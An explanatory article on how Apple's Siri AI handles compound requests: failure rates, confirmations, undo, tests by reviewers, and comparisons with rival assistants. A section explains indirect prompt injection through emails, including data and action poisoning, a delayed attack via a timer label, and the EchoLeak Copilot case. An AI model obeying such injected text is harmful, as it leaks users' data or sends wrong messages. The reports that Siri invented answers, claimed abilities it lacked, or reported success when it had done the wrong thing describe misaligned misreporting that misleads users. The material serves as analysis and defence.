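At the Group Lab, a developer asked why Apple had not taken a more flexible approach based on written skills that refer to an app's content. Apple's engineers said that schemas make different apps behave consistently, so someone who has learned to send a message with one app can expect another to work in much the same way. Schemas also let Apple support more languages without requiring each developer to translate a set of phrases.

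Safety was another reason. If Apple knows that an action sends money or changes a shared event, it can have Siri ask for confirmation. Such rules would be harder to apply to thousands of actions that developers had described in their own ways. The drawback of this consistency was that many apps could not offer Siri AI the things they did best.

Apple has since moved towards the approach the developer suggested. It announced the skills and wider app access in November, less than five months after the Group Lab. Once that access extends to apps in the App Store, the speaker company should be able to offer its bass control. It will still have to declare the action and decide what information to return. The owner's full request will work only if the music and messaging apps have done the same.

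## What happens when one part fails or needs permission?

When a request contains several commands, some can work while others fail. The software then has to determine whether to carry on with the remaining commands and whether to reverse the ones it has finished. It also has to show the user exactly what it did. A user can usually just retry a single command that fails, but retrying a compound request can repeat the parts that worked. For example, if the software sends Anna a text but fails to add an appointment, and the user repeats the whole request, Anna gets the text twice.

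Apple has published detailed rules for confirming, cancelling and undoing single actions, but has said little about how one action's failure affects the others. In June 2026, a developer asked in the Apple forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions* what happens when an action "fails or partially completes" in a multi-step flow. An Apple engineer replied only that the question belonged in a different part of the forum.

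### How errors add up

As with the photo request, the chance of complete success falls with every step. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p* and failures are unrelated, all of them succeed with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Success rate per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A request with three commands can easily need five steps, since the software may also have to look up a contact and choose between two calendars. For all five steps to succeed 95% of the time, each one has to work about 99% of the time.

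If the commands don't depend on each other, most failures are partial. If three such commands each succeed 95% of the time, at least one fails in about 14% of requests. In roughly 19 out of 20 of those requests, only one command fails.

When steps share a cause of failure, the formula underestimates the chance that they all succeed. Without an internet connection, for example, every step that needs a server will fail. If the steps always succeed or fail together, a request with five steps succeeds as often as a request with one.

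It is also too pessimistic if the software can detect an error and try again. Suppose it detects every failure and retries once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then works 99.75% of the time, and all five steps succeed about 99% of the time. If the software detects only half of the failures, all five succeed about 88% of the time.

Retrying is a good response when a server is busy, but it helps less when the software has misunderstood a command, because it will probably misinterpret the same words the same way again.

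The formula can also overestimate the chance of success. A success rate measured on single commands may not hold for a longer request, where the software also has to separate the commands and connect them. One model that Popescu and colleagues trained was very good at single calls but almost useless when a request needed several.

### A hotel booking that goes wrong

Suppose a user says, "Find my hotel confirmation, add the stay to my calendar and text it to Sam." Sam is the user's partner. With invented names for the actions, the tool calls might be:

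```
A: find_email(about = "hotel confirmation")
B: create_event(title = [hotel from A], dates = [dates from A])
C: send_message(to = "Sam", text = [booking details from A])

A → B
A → C
```

The calendar entry and the text both need the email, but neither needs the other.

Now suppose the software finds the wrong email, a confirmation for a booking that the user later cancelled. Apple's *App Intents* documentation says that an action returns a result to tell the system whether it succeeded. Here all three actions would return a success, because the mail app found an email, the calendar app saved an event, and the messaging app sent a text. A rule to stop if any action fails would therefore not stop the request.

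In a second version, the software finds the right email, but the user has two contacts called Sam. This time the software can tell that it has a problem, and it can stop, ask or continue:

| Response | Wrong email | Two contacts called Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | No help, since the software sees no error | Nobody gets a wrong message, but the stay may not reach the calendar |
| Ask | Helps if the software finds both emails, or shows the details before using them | One short question settles it |
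| Continue | The wrong stay goes into the calendar and to Sam | The calendar is right, but a guess may send the booking to the wrong Sam |

Asking the user is best for the ambiguous name, and Siri AI may do that, as in the Priya example. An Apple engineer says in the forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri may settle which item the user means before the app's action starts.

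It also matters when the software asks. Sam's name is in the request, so it could immediately ask which Sam the user means, while the user is still paying attention. It can't ask which hotel email is right until it has searched for them. A sensible assistant would also add the stay to the calendar while waiting to hear which Sam to text, because that command doesn't need the answer. Apple hasn't said whether Siri AI does this.

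### Which actions Siri confirms

Before Siri AI runs an app's action, the system estimates the action's risk and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a WWDC session for developers, explains that the system bases this estimate on the action's side effects and what is happening on the device at the time. The information about side effects is built into each action and comes from its App Schema. If the user declines, the action never runs.

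Deleting something counts as high risk. Sending data off the device or changing something shared with other people can also count. Apple does not publish a complete list, and because the risk also depends on the situation, Siri may ask permission for an action on one occasion and not on another.

Whether Siri asks for confirmation can depend on ownership, even when the action is the same. In an example from Cancio, Siri may change a personal calendar event without asking, but may ask for confirmation before changing "Crew Lunch", which other people are attending. The app has to identify shared events to the system. With Apple's *OwnershipProvidingEntity*, for example, a photo app can mark an album as shared with family or open to the public.

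Siri treats an app's content as private unless the developer marks it otherwise, and may skip the confirmation. If a developer forgets to mark shared events, Siri could move a meeting for a dozen people without checking first.

These rules suggest that, of the three steps in the hotel request, Siri AI is most likely to ask for confirmation before texting Sam, because the text sends information to another person. Searching the user's mail changes nothing, and adding an event to a private calendar affects nobody else. But Apple nearly always says that Siri "may" ask, so Siri might send even the text without confirmation.

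Developers can add their own questions. Apple's *requestConfirmation()* documentation tells them to ask before any work that might be "destructive or unsafe". An app can also offer choices beyond yes or no. In Apple's *Explore new advances in App Intents* (2025), an engineer asks a travel app to delete a collection of landmarks, and the app offers to archive it instead.

Some actions also require the user to unlock the device, because anyone holding a locked phone may be able to talk to Siri. A schema sets the minimum requirement, and developers can make it stricter but not weaker. A compound request made from the lock screen could therefore stop partway. For example, Siri might set a timer immediately but need the phone unlocked before deleting a photo.

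This protection has had at least one fault. Apple warned in its iOS 27.3 beta notes that Siri AI could sometimes show an app's data without asking the user to unlock the device, even if the developer had required unlocking. Antipov (2026) reported the warning in *Apple открыла Siri AI всем разработчикам. Но простым пользователям придётся подождать* and said there were no confirmed attacks.

### Cancelling and undoing

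An action can end early if the user stops it or it exceeds the 30-second limit. Cassinelli's *App Intents are Limited to Thirty Seconds* quotes an Apple presentation saying that the system may also end an action because it needs the resources for something else.

An app that supports cancellation receives the reason for a cancellation and a little extra time to clean up. Apple's *CancellableIntent* gives the example of a payment. If the payment times out, the app rolls it back, and if the user cancels it, the app cancels the transaction. The system can still suspend the app soon afterwards on every platform except the Mac.

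Undo applies to actions that have already finished. The engineer with the travel app deletes a collection through Siri, then swipes left with three fingers to restore it. This works only if the developer has told the system how to reverse the action. Apple keeps a single history of what people do by tapping and through Siri, so that an app can undo those actions in the right order.

All of this applies within a single app. Apple's material doesn't describe a way to undo a whole compound request across several apps, and for many requests there couldn't be one. Databases can discard a whole group of changes if one fails, but only because nobody acts on any of them until the group is complete. In the hotel example, the user could delete the calendar event, and Siri AI can edit a message the user has just sent, but Sam may already have read the original text.

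Software can limit the damage by leaving the action that is hardest to undo until last. The hotel request already has the text at the end. But if software follows the order in "Text Sam that dinner's booked for eight, then book the table" and the restaurant is full, Sam will already have a text saying dinner is booked.

### Telling the user what happened

"Done" is a poor reply to a request with three commands, especially if only two of them worked. A more useful reply would be "I've added the hotel to your calendar, but I haven't texted Sam because you have two contacts with that name."

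Siri AI has some of the information it needs to handle a failed action. Every action reports success or failure, and Apple's *App Intents updates* says that developers can now attach a readable description to a failure. Apple engineer Ed Ford says in the forum thread *muting SIRI via AppIntents* that if an app makes some progress and then crashes, the system tells the user. The user then at least knows to check before repeating the request.

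Replies also have to make sense without the screen, so Cancio advises developers to write a full spoken response for people using AirPods. But each developer writes only for their own app. Siri AI has to combine three apps' responses into one accurate answer, and Apple hasn't explained how it does that.

The developer who asked about partial failures also asked whether Apple keeps a record of Siri AI's actions, so that an app could show people what it had done for them and when. That question also went unanswered.

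### How often should Siri ask?

Confirming every step would catch more mistakes, but it would bring back the turn-by-turn exchange that compound requests are supposed to replace. With the earlier Siri, a user could split the hotel task into three requests. If Siri AI took it as one request and then confirmed each command, the user would have to speak four times, or twice if it confirmed only the text.

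If Siri asks people to confirm every calendar entry, they will probably start saying yes without listening, even when it is about to text the wrong person. Cancio tells developers to ask clarifying questions "sparingly" to avoid friction.

Apple's risk-based system is a reasonable compromise, but it's designed around the harm an action could do, not the chance that Siri has misunderstood. Adding the cancelled hotel stay to a private calendar looks safe under these rules, but the user might not discover the mistake until they arrive at the hotel.

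Siri could also ask once about several actions. The Passwords app in iOS 27 does something like this when it changes a user's passwords on several websites. 9to5Mac reports that the app may first ask for temporary access to verification codes in Messages or Mail, and that how long the access lasts depends on how many passwords need changing. The user doesn't have to approve each code.

For the hotel request, Siri could find the email and then ask, "Shall I add the Park Hotel, 12 to 14 June, to your calendar and text the details to Sam Lee?" That single question would let the user spot the wrong booking or the wrong Sam. It would work less well by voice for six or seven actions, because few people could check a list that long by ear. The user would also need a way to correct one item without starting again. Apple hasn't described Siri AI asking combined questions like this.

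### When an email influences a later action

Someone can also make a compound request go wrong on purpose. To find the hotel's dates, the language model has to read an email that somebody else wrote. If the email contains text that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called **indirect prompt injection** because the instruction is in something the model reads rather than in what the user typed.

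Apple's security session describes two possible effects of an attack. In "data poisoning", the model takes the action the user wanted but with the wrong details, such as sending a message to the attacker instead of the user's mother. In "action poisoning", the model takes a different action.

The effect can also be delayed, even with a seemingly harmless action like setting a timer. The model can write a label for the timer, and misleading text in that label could influence the model when the user later asks for a list of timers. This is one reason Apple's system considers the current situation as well as the type of action.

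The session also cites programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The hotel request has all three because it reads a private mailbox, anyone can send email to that mailbox, and the last command sends a text. If the user made the same requests separately, they would see the email before asking for the text. A compound request removes that pause unless Siri asks for confirmation.

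Apple says in its *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) that it limits what the model is allowed to do and treats untrusted content as data, not instructions. The security session gives developers more specific measures:

- removing sensitive details before the model sees them
- marking outside text as untrusted
- asking the user to confirm risky actions
- requiring an unlocked device.

Apple said it had used "some of these" in designing Siri AI, without saying which.

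Marking text as untrusted makes the model less likely to obey it, but the model can still do so. A confirmation is a stronger protection because ordinary software blocks the action until the user agrees, though it still depends on the user noticing that the recipient is wrong. Apple told developers that solving the problem is "an active research area" and that the best approach for now is to understand the risk and reduce it.

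*Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), posted on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog the day after Apple announced Siri AI, calls such assistants "a nightmare case of the lethal trifecta". They read emails and texts from strangers, can access nearly everything on the device, and can send messages. The post is an independent critique of the design, not a test of Siri AI, which wasn't yet available to the public. Its main point, that private processing doesn't prevent attacks that exploit this combination, is hard to dispute because those attacks work through actions the assistant is allowed to take.

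Attacks like this have worked on other companies' products. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A single email could make the assistant leak private data when the user later asked about something unrelated. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it. The case shows that a large company can release an assistant with such a flaw, though it isn't evidence that Siri AI has the same one.

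In the same article, Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, says the difficulty is "the chain of permissions and actions" connecting a model to many apps and services. Even if each app is secure, the model can still carry something harmful from one to the next.

### Personal data moving between apps

Even without an attacker, an assistant that works across apps can share more than the user intended. Federighi repeated to journalists, including Welch (2026) in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, the promise that requests are "never stored". That promise covers only how Apple processes requests.

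According to the post on Green's blog, Apple's system is probably good enough to keep Apple and Google from seeing people's data during processing. But a useful assistant also has to send information out, and privacy then depends on its "discretion and judgement".

The post gives the example of a business dinner for six. To choose a restaurant, the assistant needs to know that a guest called Mike has an allergy, which it can learn from the user's messages. Those messages may also reveal that Mike is having an affair. If the assistant sends a search service a long list of facts about the guests, it could disclose far more than the search requires, even if the private processing works perfectly.

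A commenter on the post disputes part of this. As they understand it, Siri AI's models can't reach the public internet, and its general knowledge comes from an index Apple maintains. The commenter cites no sources, but the claim fits Apple's description of its World Knowledge Service. If the claim is right, searches are less dangerous than the post suggests, but messages and calendar invitations still leave the device.

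This problem can arise in ordinary requests like the hotel one. The user asked Siri to text "it" to Sam, which could mean just the hotel's name and dates or the whole confirmation, including the price and booking number. Which one Siri sends hardly matters between partners, but it matters more if the recipient is a client, or if the hotel was meant to be a surprise for someone in a group chat.

Florian Schaub, who studies privacy at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that most consumers lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing specifications lets researchers and regulators test Apple's claims. Such tests can show whether a server keeps data, but not whether Siri AI will choose the right details to put in a text.

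Users can also restrict what the assistant sees. Klosowski (2026) wrote in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the new Siri is far more powerful but that this comes "at the cost of deeper access". If Siri AI couldn't read the user's mail, however, it couldn't find the hotel confirmation, and the other two commands would lack the information they need.

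## How well does it work in tests?

Siri AI can carry out several commands from one request, but published tests suggest it doesn't do so reliably. Reviewers generally like the new assistant, though they mostly describe trying single commands. The results of the few compound requests they report range from complete success to Siri doing only the first half. As of early December 2026, neither Apple nor any independent tester appears to have published a success rate for compound requests.

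### Two commands in one sentence

The most direct evidence comes from a discussion on the MacRumors forum. In June 2026, a user called iFanaddic tried the first beta of iOS 27 on an iPhone 16 Pro in Canada and sorted 46 requests by how well they worked. Four of them contain two commands:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Set a timer and play a particular song | Worked |
| Turn off the lights and turn on the flashlight | Siri did only the first action |
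| Archive all emails from a sender and unsubscribe from their mailing list | Siri archived the emails but couldn't unsubscribe |
| Turn off all the lights and play music on all HomePods | Failed |

The flashlight request is the most informative because iFanaddic tried it in both orders. Siri did whichever action came first, so it could do each one, and the problem was almost certainly in how it handled the second command. An assistant that looks for only one intent would behave the same way. Perhaps the beta still used some of the earlier Siri's software for simple commands. iFanaddic noticed that Siri seemed to tell the same jokes as in previous versions, but this is weak evidence of that, because Apple could easily have kept the jokes and replaced everything else.

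The email request, by contrast, failed because Siri had no way to unsubscribe from a mailing list, so splitting it into two requests would presumably not have helped. iFanaddic doesn't say which half of the HomePod request failed or whether either command worked alone, so it's impossible to tell whether combining them caused the failure.

Other testers had more success when the commands were all of one kind. After a month with the beta, Viticci (2026) wrote in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* that Siri AI "can often perform multiple requests in one go". His example was setting several timers. Another tester, whose early hands-on article is excerpted in OODA Loop's *I tried Siri AI, and so far it actually works*, found that it could add all the football matches listed in an email or a badly formatted flyer to the calendar.

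Each task repeats a single action with different details. That would save a parent with a term's worth of matches a good deal of typing, but the software doesn't have to recognise different kinds of command or match each detail to the right app. iFanaddic's timer and song involve two unrelated actions, so they are closer to Bloomberg's example of a weather check, an appointment and a message.

Mark Gurman, who wrote the Bloomberg report, tested Siri AI for a couple of days in June on an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* summarises his results, which were mostly good. He had Siri move an appointment that he identified only by the person he was meeting, rename it, and replace a dial-in number with a street address. The summary doesn't say whether he asked for these three changes in one request, and it doesn't mention the weather, appointment and message request.

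### One request, 20 attempts

Another user in iFanaddic's discussion repeated a chained request often enough to give a rough success rate. While driving, this user asked Siri to identify the song playing on the radio service SiriusXM, find it in Apple Music and add it to a playlist there. About 20 attempts in one week ended as follows:

- 5 succeeded.
- In 6, Siri said it couldn't complete the request because SiriusXM didn't support that function.
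- In 9, Siri reported an error with Apple Music and suggested trying again later.

That is a success rate of about 25%, but 20 attempts are too few to measure it precisely. If the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%, so the results are compatible with a request that rarely works and with one that works about half the time.

The six refusals are odd because Siri had completed the same task at other times. The model may have planned it differently each time, for example by sometimes trying to get the song's title from the SiriusXM app and sometimes recognising the song by its sound. The Apple Music errors look more like a fault in one app or its servers. Siri finished 5 of the 14 attempts it didn't refuse, or 36%.

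Driving may have made the results worse. iFanaddic found that Siri had some limits only in CarPlay, Apple's system for using an iPhone through a car's screen. The user with the playlist doesn't mention CarPlay or give a software version, although the discussion is about the beta.

Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, also got different results when he repeated a request. For *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), he used the first developer beta to rerun requests from a 2010 demonstration of Siri, made before Apple bought it. One was a single command to book a table for two at a restaurant in San Jose. Sometimes Siri said it couldn't book the table but could add the dinner to his calendar or call the restaurant. Other times it added the dinner to the calendar first and then offered to call. The second response is riskier because it leaves an unbooked dinner in his calendar.

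In a smaller test, Siri failed to pass a result from one app to another. Brown (2026), in *testing Siri*, reported that Siri quickly generated a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge but couldn't export it directly to Final Cut Pro, Apple's video editor. Brown doesn't say whether he asked for both steps at once, but the transfer failed either way. Apple has explained that transfer less than any other part of the process.

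### Tasks with one step per request

Siri AI did better when people split a task into steps themselves. Cult of Mac's *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026) describes about 20 requests made with the first developer beta, many modelled on Apple's demonstrations at WWDC.

In the concert demonstration, Siri's first attempt failed because it missed a singer's festival date in Germany. With a different singer, it found the right show, explained how to get tickets, set a reminder for the ticket lottery and played one of her new songs. Each request depended on the conversation so far. For example, Siri had to work out from context who "her" meant in "her new singles".

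The party demonstration went less smoothly. Siri suggested dishes for a baseball game between Cleveland and Cincinnati and brought up a dessert the tester had made, but dated it to six years ago instead of the previous month. It then put everything into a menu and made a shopping list, which included ground beef for chili but no beans, tomato sauce or onions.

Apple's demonstration ended with Siri sending the menu to a group chat. The Cult of Mac article doesn't mention trying that, so it doesn't show whether Siri could make and send a menu from a single request.

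In the third demonstration, which used files on a Mac, Siri compared two computers from old brochures, found a year-old email exchange about failing parts in such machines, explained the problem and drafted a reply. This worked, and the sequence is longer than find, edit and send. But the tester describes it as a "set of questions", and a person who sees each answer can correct a mistake before it affects the next step.

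Some of Siri's mistakes in the same article would have been harmful in a chain of commands. When asked how many computers were in a spreadsheet that listed 49, Siri answered "two" and named two that the tester no longer owned. Someone who reads that answer can see it's wrong, but if the same request had also told Siri to send the figure to an insurer, the message could have gone out before anyone noticed.

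Heer's other requests from 2010 also contained one command each. Siri found a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, a request earlier versions had always got wrong for him, and gave him directions in response to the scrambled sentence "Take me drunk I'm home". It couldn't book a table or buy cinema tickets. He concluded it was better than any Siri Apple had released and almost as good as the 2010 demonstration.

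Techlicious compared the July beta with the old Siri over a couple of weeks. The tester asked the new Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, asked which other alarms were set for around that time, and then told it to turn "those" on as well. Siri turned on two more, at 7:33 and 7:36. The tester said the old Siri would have lost track as soon as the user stopped naming exact times.

These results are good evidence that Siri AI can keep track of a task over several turns, but weaker evidence about chained requests, where Siri also has to divide up the task on its own.

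### Errors in the beta

Viticci praised Siri's handling of multiple requests but also had serious complaints, which *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of reactions on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes. He often got the message "Uh oh, something went wrong" with no explanation. Sometimes Siri failed to answer a spoken question, then answered the same question when he typed it a few seconds later. He also found that its actions in Apple's own apps were "very inconsistent" and that it claimed abilities it didn't have.

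The last problem matters most for compound requests, because the user may not know which parts still need doing.

Other users got the same error message. In the Apple forum thread *Siri AI broken*, a beta tester got it repeatedly when asking for the date of the next Friday the 13th, and restarting the device didn't help. In iFanaddic's discussion, another user got an error from "remind me to call Scott at 2pm", which the old Siri had always handled easily. Siri has to handle basic single commands like these before it can handle several in one request.

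The beta also caused trouble for Shortcuts, the main way to run several actions with the earlier Siri. A third user in that discussion found that Siri couldn't run a shortcut called "Silence" by name. After the user rebuilt and renamed some shortcuts, they usually worked. The user's devices were still indexing their content, which may have contributed to the problem.

Reviewers disagreed about how much these faults mattered. In his beta-period post *The New Siri AI*, Benjamin Mayo called Siri "reliably intelligent" despite "bugs and glitches". He found it could "pretty reliably" find and use an action if the app's developer had provided one. For example, he could look at a place in Maps and have Siri add it to his calendar for the weekend, with no further steps.

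The Techlicious tester never caught Siri inventing an answer, which seems to contradict Viticci, but the two may have tried different things. Viticci uses AI agents for much of his work and admits he spent his first weeks trying to replace one with Siri AI, while Techlicious tested everyday tasks such as alarms and football results. Even on those tasks, Siri wrongly said a contact had never called the tester.

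Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, agreed with the journalist Joanna Stern, who had used the new Siri for a week and found it very good. But he wanted other companies' apps to let Siri do more, and wrote that the work he does with Anthropic's Claude is far beyond what Siri can do.

### The released version

The largest test used the software that Apple released in September. Technology writer David Pogue gave Siri AI 125 requests and published the results that week. Snell (2026) wrote in *David Pogue tests Siri AI* that the results included "some surprising successes and a few failures". Snell thought the failures showed where Apple needed to improve, especially in connecting Siri to more apps, such as Health.

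If "a few" means fewer than a dozen, Siri succeeded more than 90% of the time. That would be a very good result for an assistant that had struggled with simple reminders in June. However, that rate would cover all 125 requests, and Snell doesn't separate compound requests from single ones. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, also presented the test as a success and called Siri AI "a huge upgrade".

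Pogue followed it with *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), a log of his own use that includes 14 requests from about 24 hours in late September. All were single commands, and by a generous count, 12 worked. Siri told him his flight time while he was packing, found his hotel membership number while he was at the reception desk, and sent his wife the photo on his screen when he said, "Send this to Nicki."

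The two failures were simple requests. Siri couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Apple's Tim Cook. When he asked for the nearest place to eat, it sent him to a vending machine inside a locked federal building about 450 feet away.

Siri can also make a compound request unnecessary by suggesting the second step itself. In one exchange in the log, Pogue asked for the date of his son's university family weekend, and Siri answered and then offered to add it to his calendar. This takes an extra turn, but the user can check the date before saying yes and doesn't have to think of both commands beforehand.

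Other reviews from September are mostly favourable too:

- Moren (2026), in *iOS 27 Review*, found Siri AI "impressively" capable at times, after months with the beta. While driving, he had it find an old podcast episode from a description of its subject, then said, "Play that." He also warned of misunderstandings and invented answers.
- Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the released version "really capable". His main complaint was that it took several seconds to pause audio, which he thought should be instant.
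- TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* describes five jobs that the writer normally gave to ChatGPT's voice mode. The writer hadn't expected Siri to be so good at them.

One of Moren's successes may have been a compound request, though he doesn't quote his exact words. His wife had texted him about a pool party, and he asked Siri when it was and who would be there. Siri answered both questions and worked out which person an ambiguous name referred to, because the name appeared near that of the person's partner. But answering two questions about one party is easier than carrying out two actions in different apps.

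Viticci had also become more positive. In his September review, *iOS and iPadOS 27* (2026), he called Siri AI "a breath of fresh air", but still rated its models as "subpar compared to the competition". He also described iOS 27 as the most stable version of the system he had ever tested. That doesn't establish that Siri AI's errors had gone, because he had found the system as a whole stable since the first beta, when Siri AI was giving him frequent errors.

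### How far to trust these results

The tests differ so much that combining their scores would be meaningless:

| Test | Date in 2026 | Software | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFanaddic | June | First beta | 46 | 16 worked, 6 partly worked, 24 failed |
| SiriusXM playlist | Not given | Probably a beta | 1, repeated about 20 times | 5 attempts succeeded |
| Pixel Envy | June | First developer beta | 5, plus follow-ups | Mostly good, but no bookings or tickets |
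| Cult of Mac | June | First developer beta | About 20 | Mostly good |
| Pogue's 125 tests | September | Released version | 125 | "A few failures", according to Snell |
| Pogue's log | September | Released version | 14 | About 12 worked |

Siri AI fully handled about a third of iFanaddic's list and apparently the great majority of Pogue's. Three months of improvements by Apple probably explain part of the gap, but the choice of requests could also explain a lot of it. iFanaddic wanted to find the limits of the data Siri could use, so the list includes many questions about workouts, door locks and listening history. Pogue had used the beta all summer, "growing more and more excited", and would have known by September what Siri was good at. He also chose a busy day for his log to show Siri's potential.

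Both choices were reasonable, because a list of difficult requests helps other testers find faults and a list of useful ones helps readers decide what to try. But neither list is a representative sample of what people ask Siri, and nobody knows what proportion of such a sample would be compound requests.

Most of the reported successes are also single attempts. Heer's restaurant and the SiriusXM playlist show that the same words can produce different results, so a request that worked once might fail the next day. Some of iFanaddic's failed requests might likewise have worked on another try. The first post in that discussion is a wiki that some other forum members can edit, so some results may not be iFanaddic's own.

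A better test would give Siri each command alone, then the same commands together, and repeat both many times on one version of the software. If "turn on the flashlight" worked 98% of the time alone but 40% of the time as a second command, the difference would show how much less reliable it became when combined with another command. Measuring a success rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 attempts. The tester would have to score independent and chained requests separately and check the results in the apps themselves, because Siri can report success when it has done the wrong thing.

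No one seems to have published such a test. The tests here date from September or earlier, so they don't cover the 27.2 updates that Apple released in October. Apple may have fixed faults from June, such as the one with the flashlight, months ago.

Apple's published model evaluations don't show how well Siri handles several commands in one request, because the graders judged answers and didn't check what happened on a phone. A model could score very well and still fail to turn on the flashlight. Robby Walker's leaked 2025 estimate doesn't show this either, because it concerned a version that Apple never released.

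## Was Siri behind other assistants, and is it still?

Siri was years behind Google's and Samsung's assistants at handling requests containing several commands, though for a long time it was roughly level with Amazon's Alexa. Siri AI has closed much of the gap, but by the time Apple released it, some rivals offered agents that can operate apps and websites and work on a task for much longer.

### The first compound requests

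Gurman wrote in March that Google's older voice assistant could handle several requests at once in the 2010s. He was right, and Samsung had announced something harder a few months before Google.

On 19 July 2017, Samsung (2017) introduced English voice control for Bixby, the assistant on its Galaxy S8 and S8+ phones. One of its examples chained two commands: "find photos I took in Spain and create an album called 'Vacation.'" In 2026, Gurman was still describing a similar photo request as a future Siri feature.

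Samsung said people could do almost anything in its main apps by voice that they could do by touch. Support for other companies' apps was only preliminary. A later Samsung press release promoted Quick Commands, which replaced a sequence of commands with one phrase, much like a Siri shortcut. Both press releases are advertising, so they show what Samsung offered but not how often it worked.

The evidence for Google is better because journalists tried its feature themselves. In November 2017, they found that the Google Home speaker could take two commands at once. Android Police (2017) gave the examples "Turn on the TV and give me the weather forecast" and "turn off my lamp and turn on my light strip". The commands in each pair are independent. The second pair is almost the same as one that iDrop News and Hueblog found Siri couldn't handle.

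The Verge's *Google Home can now handle two commands at once* (2017) reports that, when given three commands, the speaker said it couldn't handle them all and then seemed to pick one at random. The two-command feature also appeared to be missing from Google's assistant on phones, so Android users probably had no advantage over iPhone users unless they also owned the speaker.

Google announced the feature as Multiple Actions in May 2018. In *The future of the Google Assistant*, Huffman (2018) gave the example "What's the weather like in New York and in Austin?", which is only one action applied to two cities.

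A month later, Google raised the limit to three. In *Google Home Can Now Handle 3 Voice Commands at Once*, Price (2018) described asking for the weather, the news and some music in one request. But a reporter for Android Police (2018) spent most of an hour trying combinations of three and never got more than two to work, although a UK user had reported success. On an undated help page, Google promises only two queries joined by "and", and only in US English. None of Google's examples from this period uses the result of one command in the next.

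Amazon was slower to support several commands in one request. In November 2017, it introduced routines, which users set up in an app to run several actions when they say a phrase such as "Alexa, good morning". In March 2018, it added Follow-Up Mode, which let people make a second request without saying "Alexa" again. According to MacRumors (2018), Alexa still couldn't respond to "Turn the lights on and set the thermostat to 70" as a single request.

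The reason was much the same as for Siri. Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows “peanut butter” is one shopping-list item, not two* (2018) explained that typical systems allowed only one intent for each thing a user said. Amazon's researchers were trying to change this. Amazon Science's *Alexa, Turn Down the Lights and Play Music* describes a program that turns "add apples and oranges to shopping list and play music" into a tree, with "and" at the top and a branch for each command.

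Drawing enough trees to train the program would have taken experts a long time, so the researchers automatically converted examples that Amazon had already labelled with single intents. They also let the program copy words straight from the request, which helped with names that weren't in its training data and improved its accuracy on Alexa requests by an average of 61%. The article doesn't give the final accuracy or announce a new Alexa feature.

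Alexa eventually got a feature that Amazon called multiple commands. Aguilar and Priest, in *The Only Alexa Command List You'll Ever Need*, give the examples of playing folk music at volume six and adding bread, milk and eggs to a shopping list. Neither example combines two different actions, and the earlier Siri could also add several items to a list.

### Gemini and Alexa+

Language models let Google and Amazon go much further in 2025. On 22 January, *All the Android updates coming to the Samsung Galaxy S25 series* (Shroff, 2025) announced that Gemini could take several actions across apps from a single prompt. It could handle a chained request such as finding outdoor restaurants in Google Maps and drafting a text to a friend with the options.

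The feature was available immediately on Android, the web and iOS, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app gets multi-Extension prompts, Project Astra coming to Pixel and S25*. iPhone owners could therefore give several commands in one request in Google's app long before they could try Siri AI. But Gemini worked through Extensions, which connect it to particular apps and services, so it couldn't act in every app a user had.

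Google's example also ends with a draft. A Samsung support page for the newer Galaxy S26 describes finding something and sending it "all in one go", then warns that the user may have to tap Send.

A longer request caused more trouble. In Tom's Guide's *I tested the Samsung Galaxy S25's Gemini cross-app actions*, the tester asked Gemini to find a bar, add a time to the calendar and send the details to a friend. Gemini connected Maps and the calendar but wouldn't send the message, and it once reported that a contact it had found earlier didn't exist. The tester had to split the job in two. Google has released much better models since, so the test is a poor guide to Gemini now, but it shows that Google's announcement, like Apple's, described more than the first version could reliably do.

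Amazon also had a long delay. Fortune (2025) reported that the company announced what became Alexa+ in September 2023, and that technical problems, "structural dysfunction" and slow responses repeatedly held it up. Amazon presented the finished design in February 2025, but Fortune's reviewer was still using an invitation-only early-access version that July, 22 months after the first announcement. Apple released Siri AI 27 months after its 2024 promise.

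Amazon says in its launch post that Alexa+ can make several calls in a row to other companies' services. For example, a user can ask it in one request to reserve lunch at a favourite restaurant and text the plan to a friend. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* has an example with independent commands: "Turn on the kitchen and living room lights, and open my blinds." Follow-Up Mode couldn't have handled that in one request.

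These are Amazon's examples, and neither page gives a success rate. The lunch request depends on Alexa+ having a way to book that restaurant. If a company doesn't offer a suitable connection, Amazon says Alexa+ can complete the task on the company's website.

### Calling actions and operating screens

The two methods Amazon describes are very different. Calling a company's service is much like the way Siri AI uses the actions that apps declare. An agent that operates a screen works more like a person:

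1. The software gives the model the user's goal and an image or description of the screen.
2. The model chooses a step, such as tapping a button or typing in a box.
3. The software carries out that step and captures the new screen.
4. The model chooses the next step, and so on until it finishes or needs the user.

The advantage is that the agent can use apps whose developers never prepared them for an assistant. Google tells app makers on its Android Developers site that Gemini's automation doesn't require "code or major engineering work".

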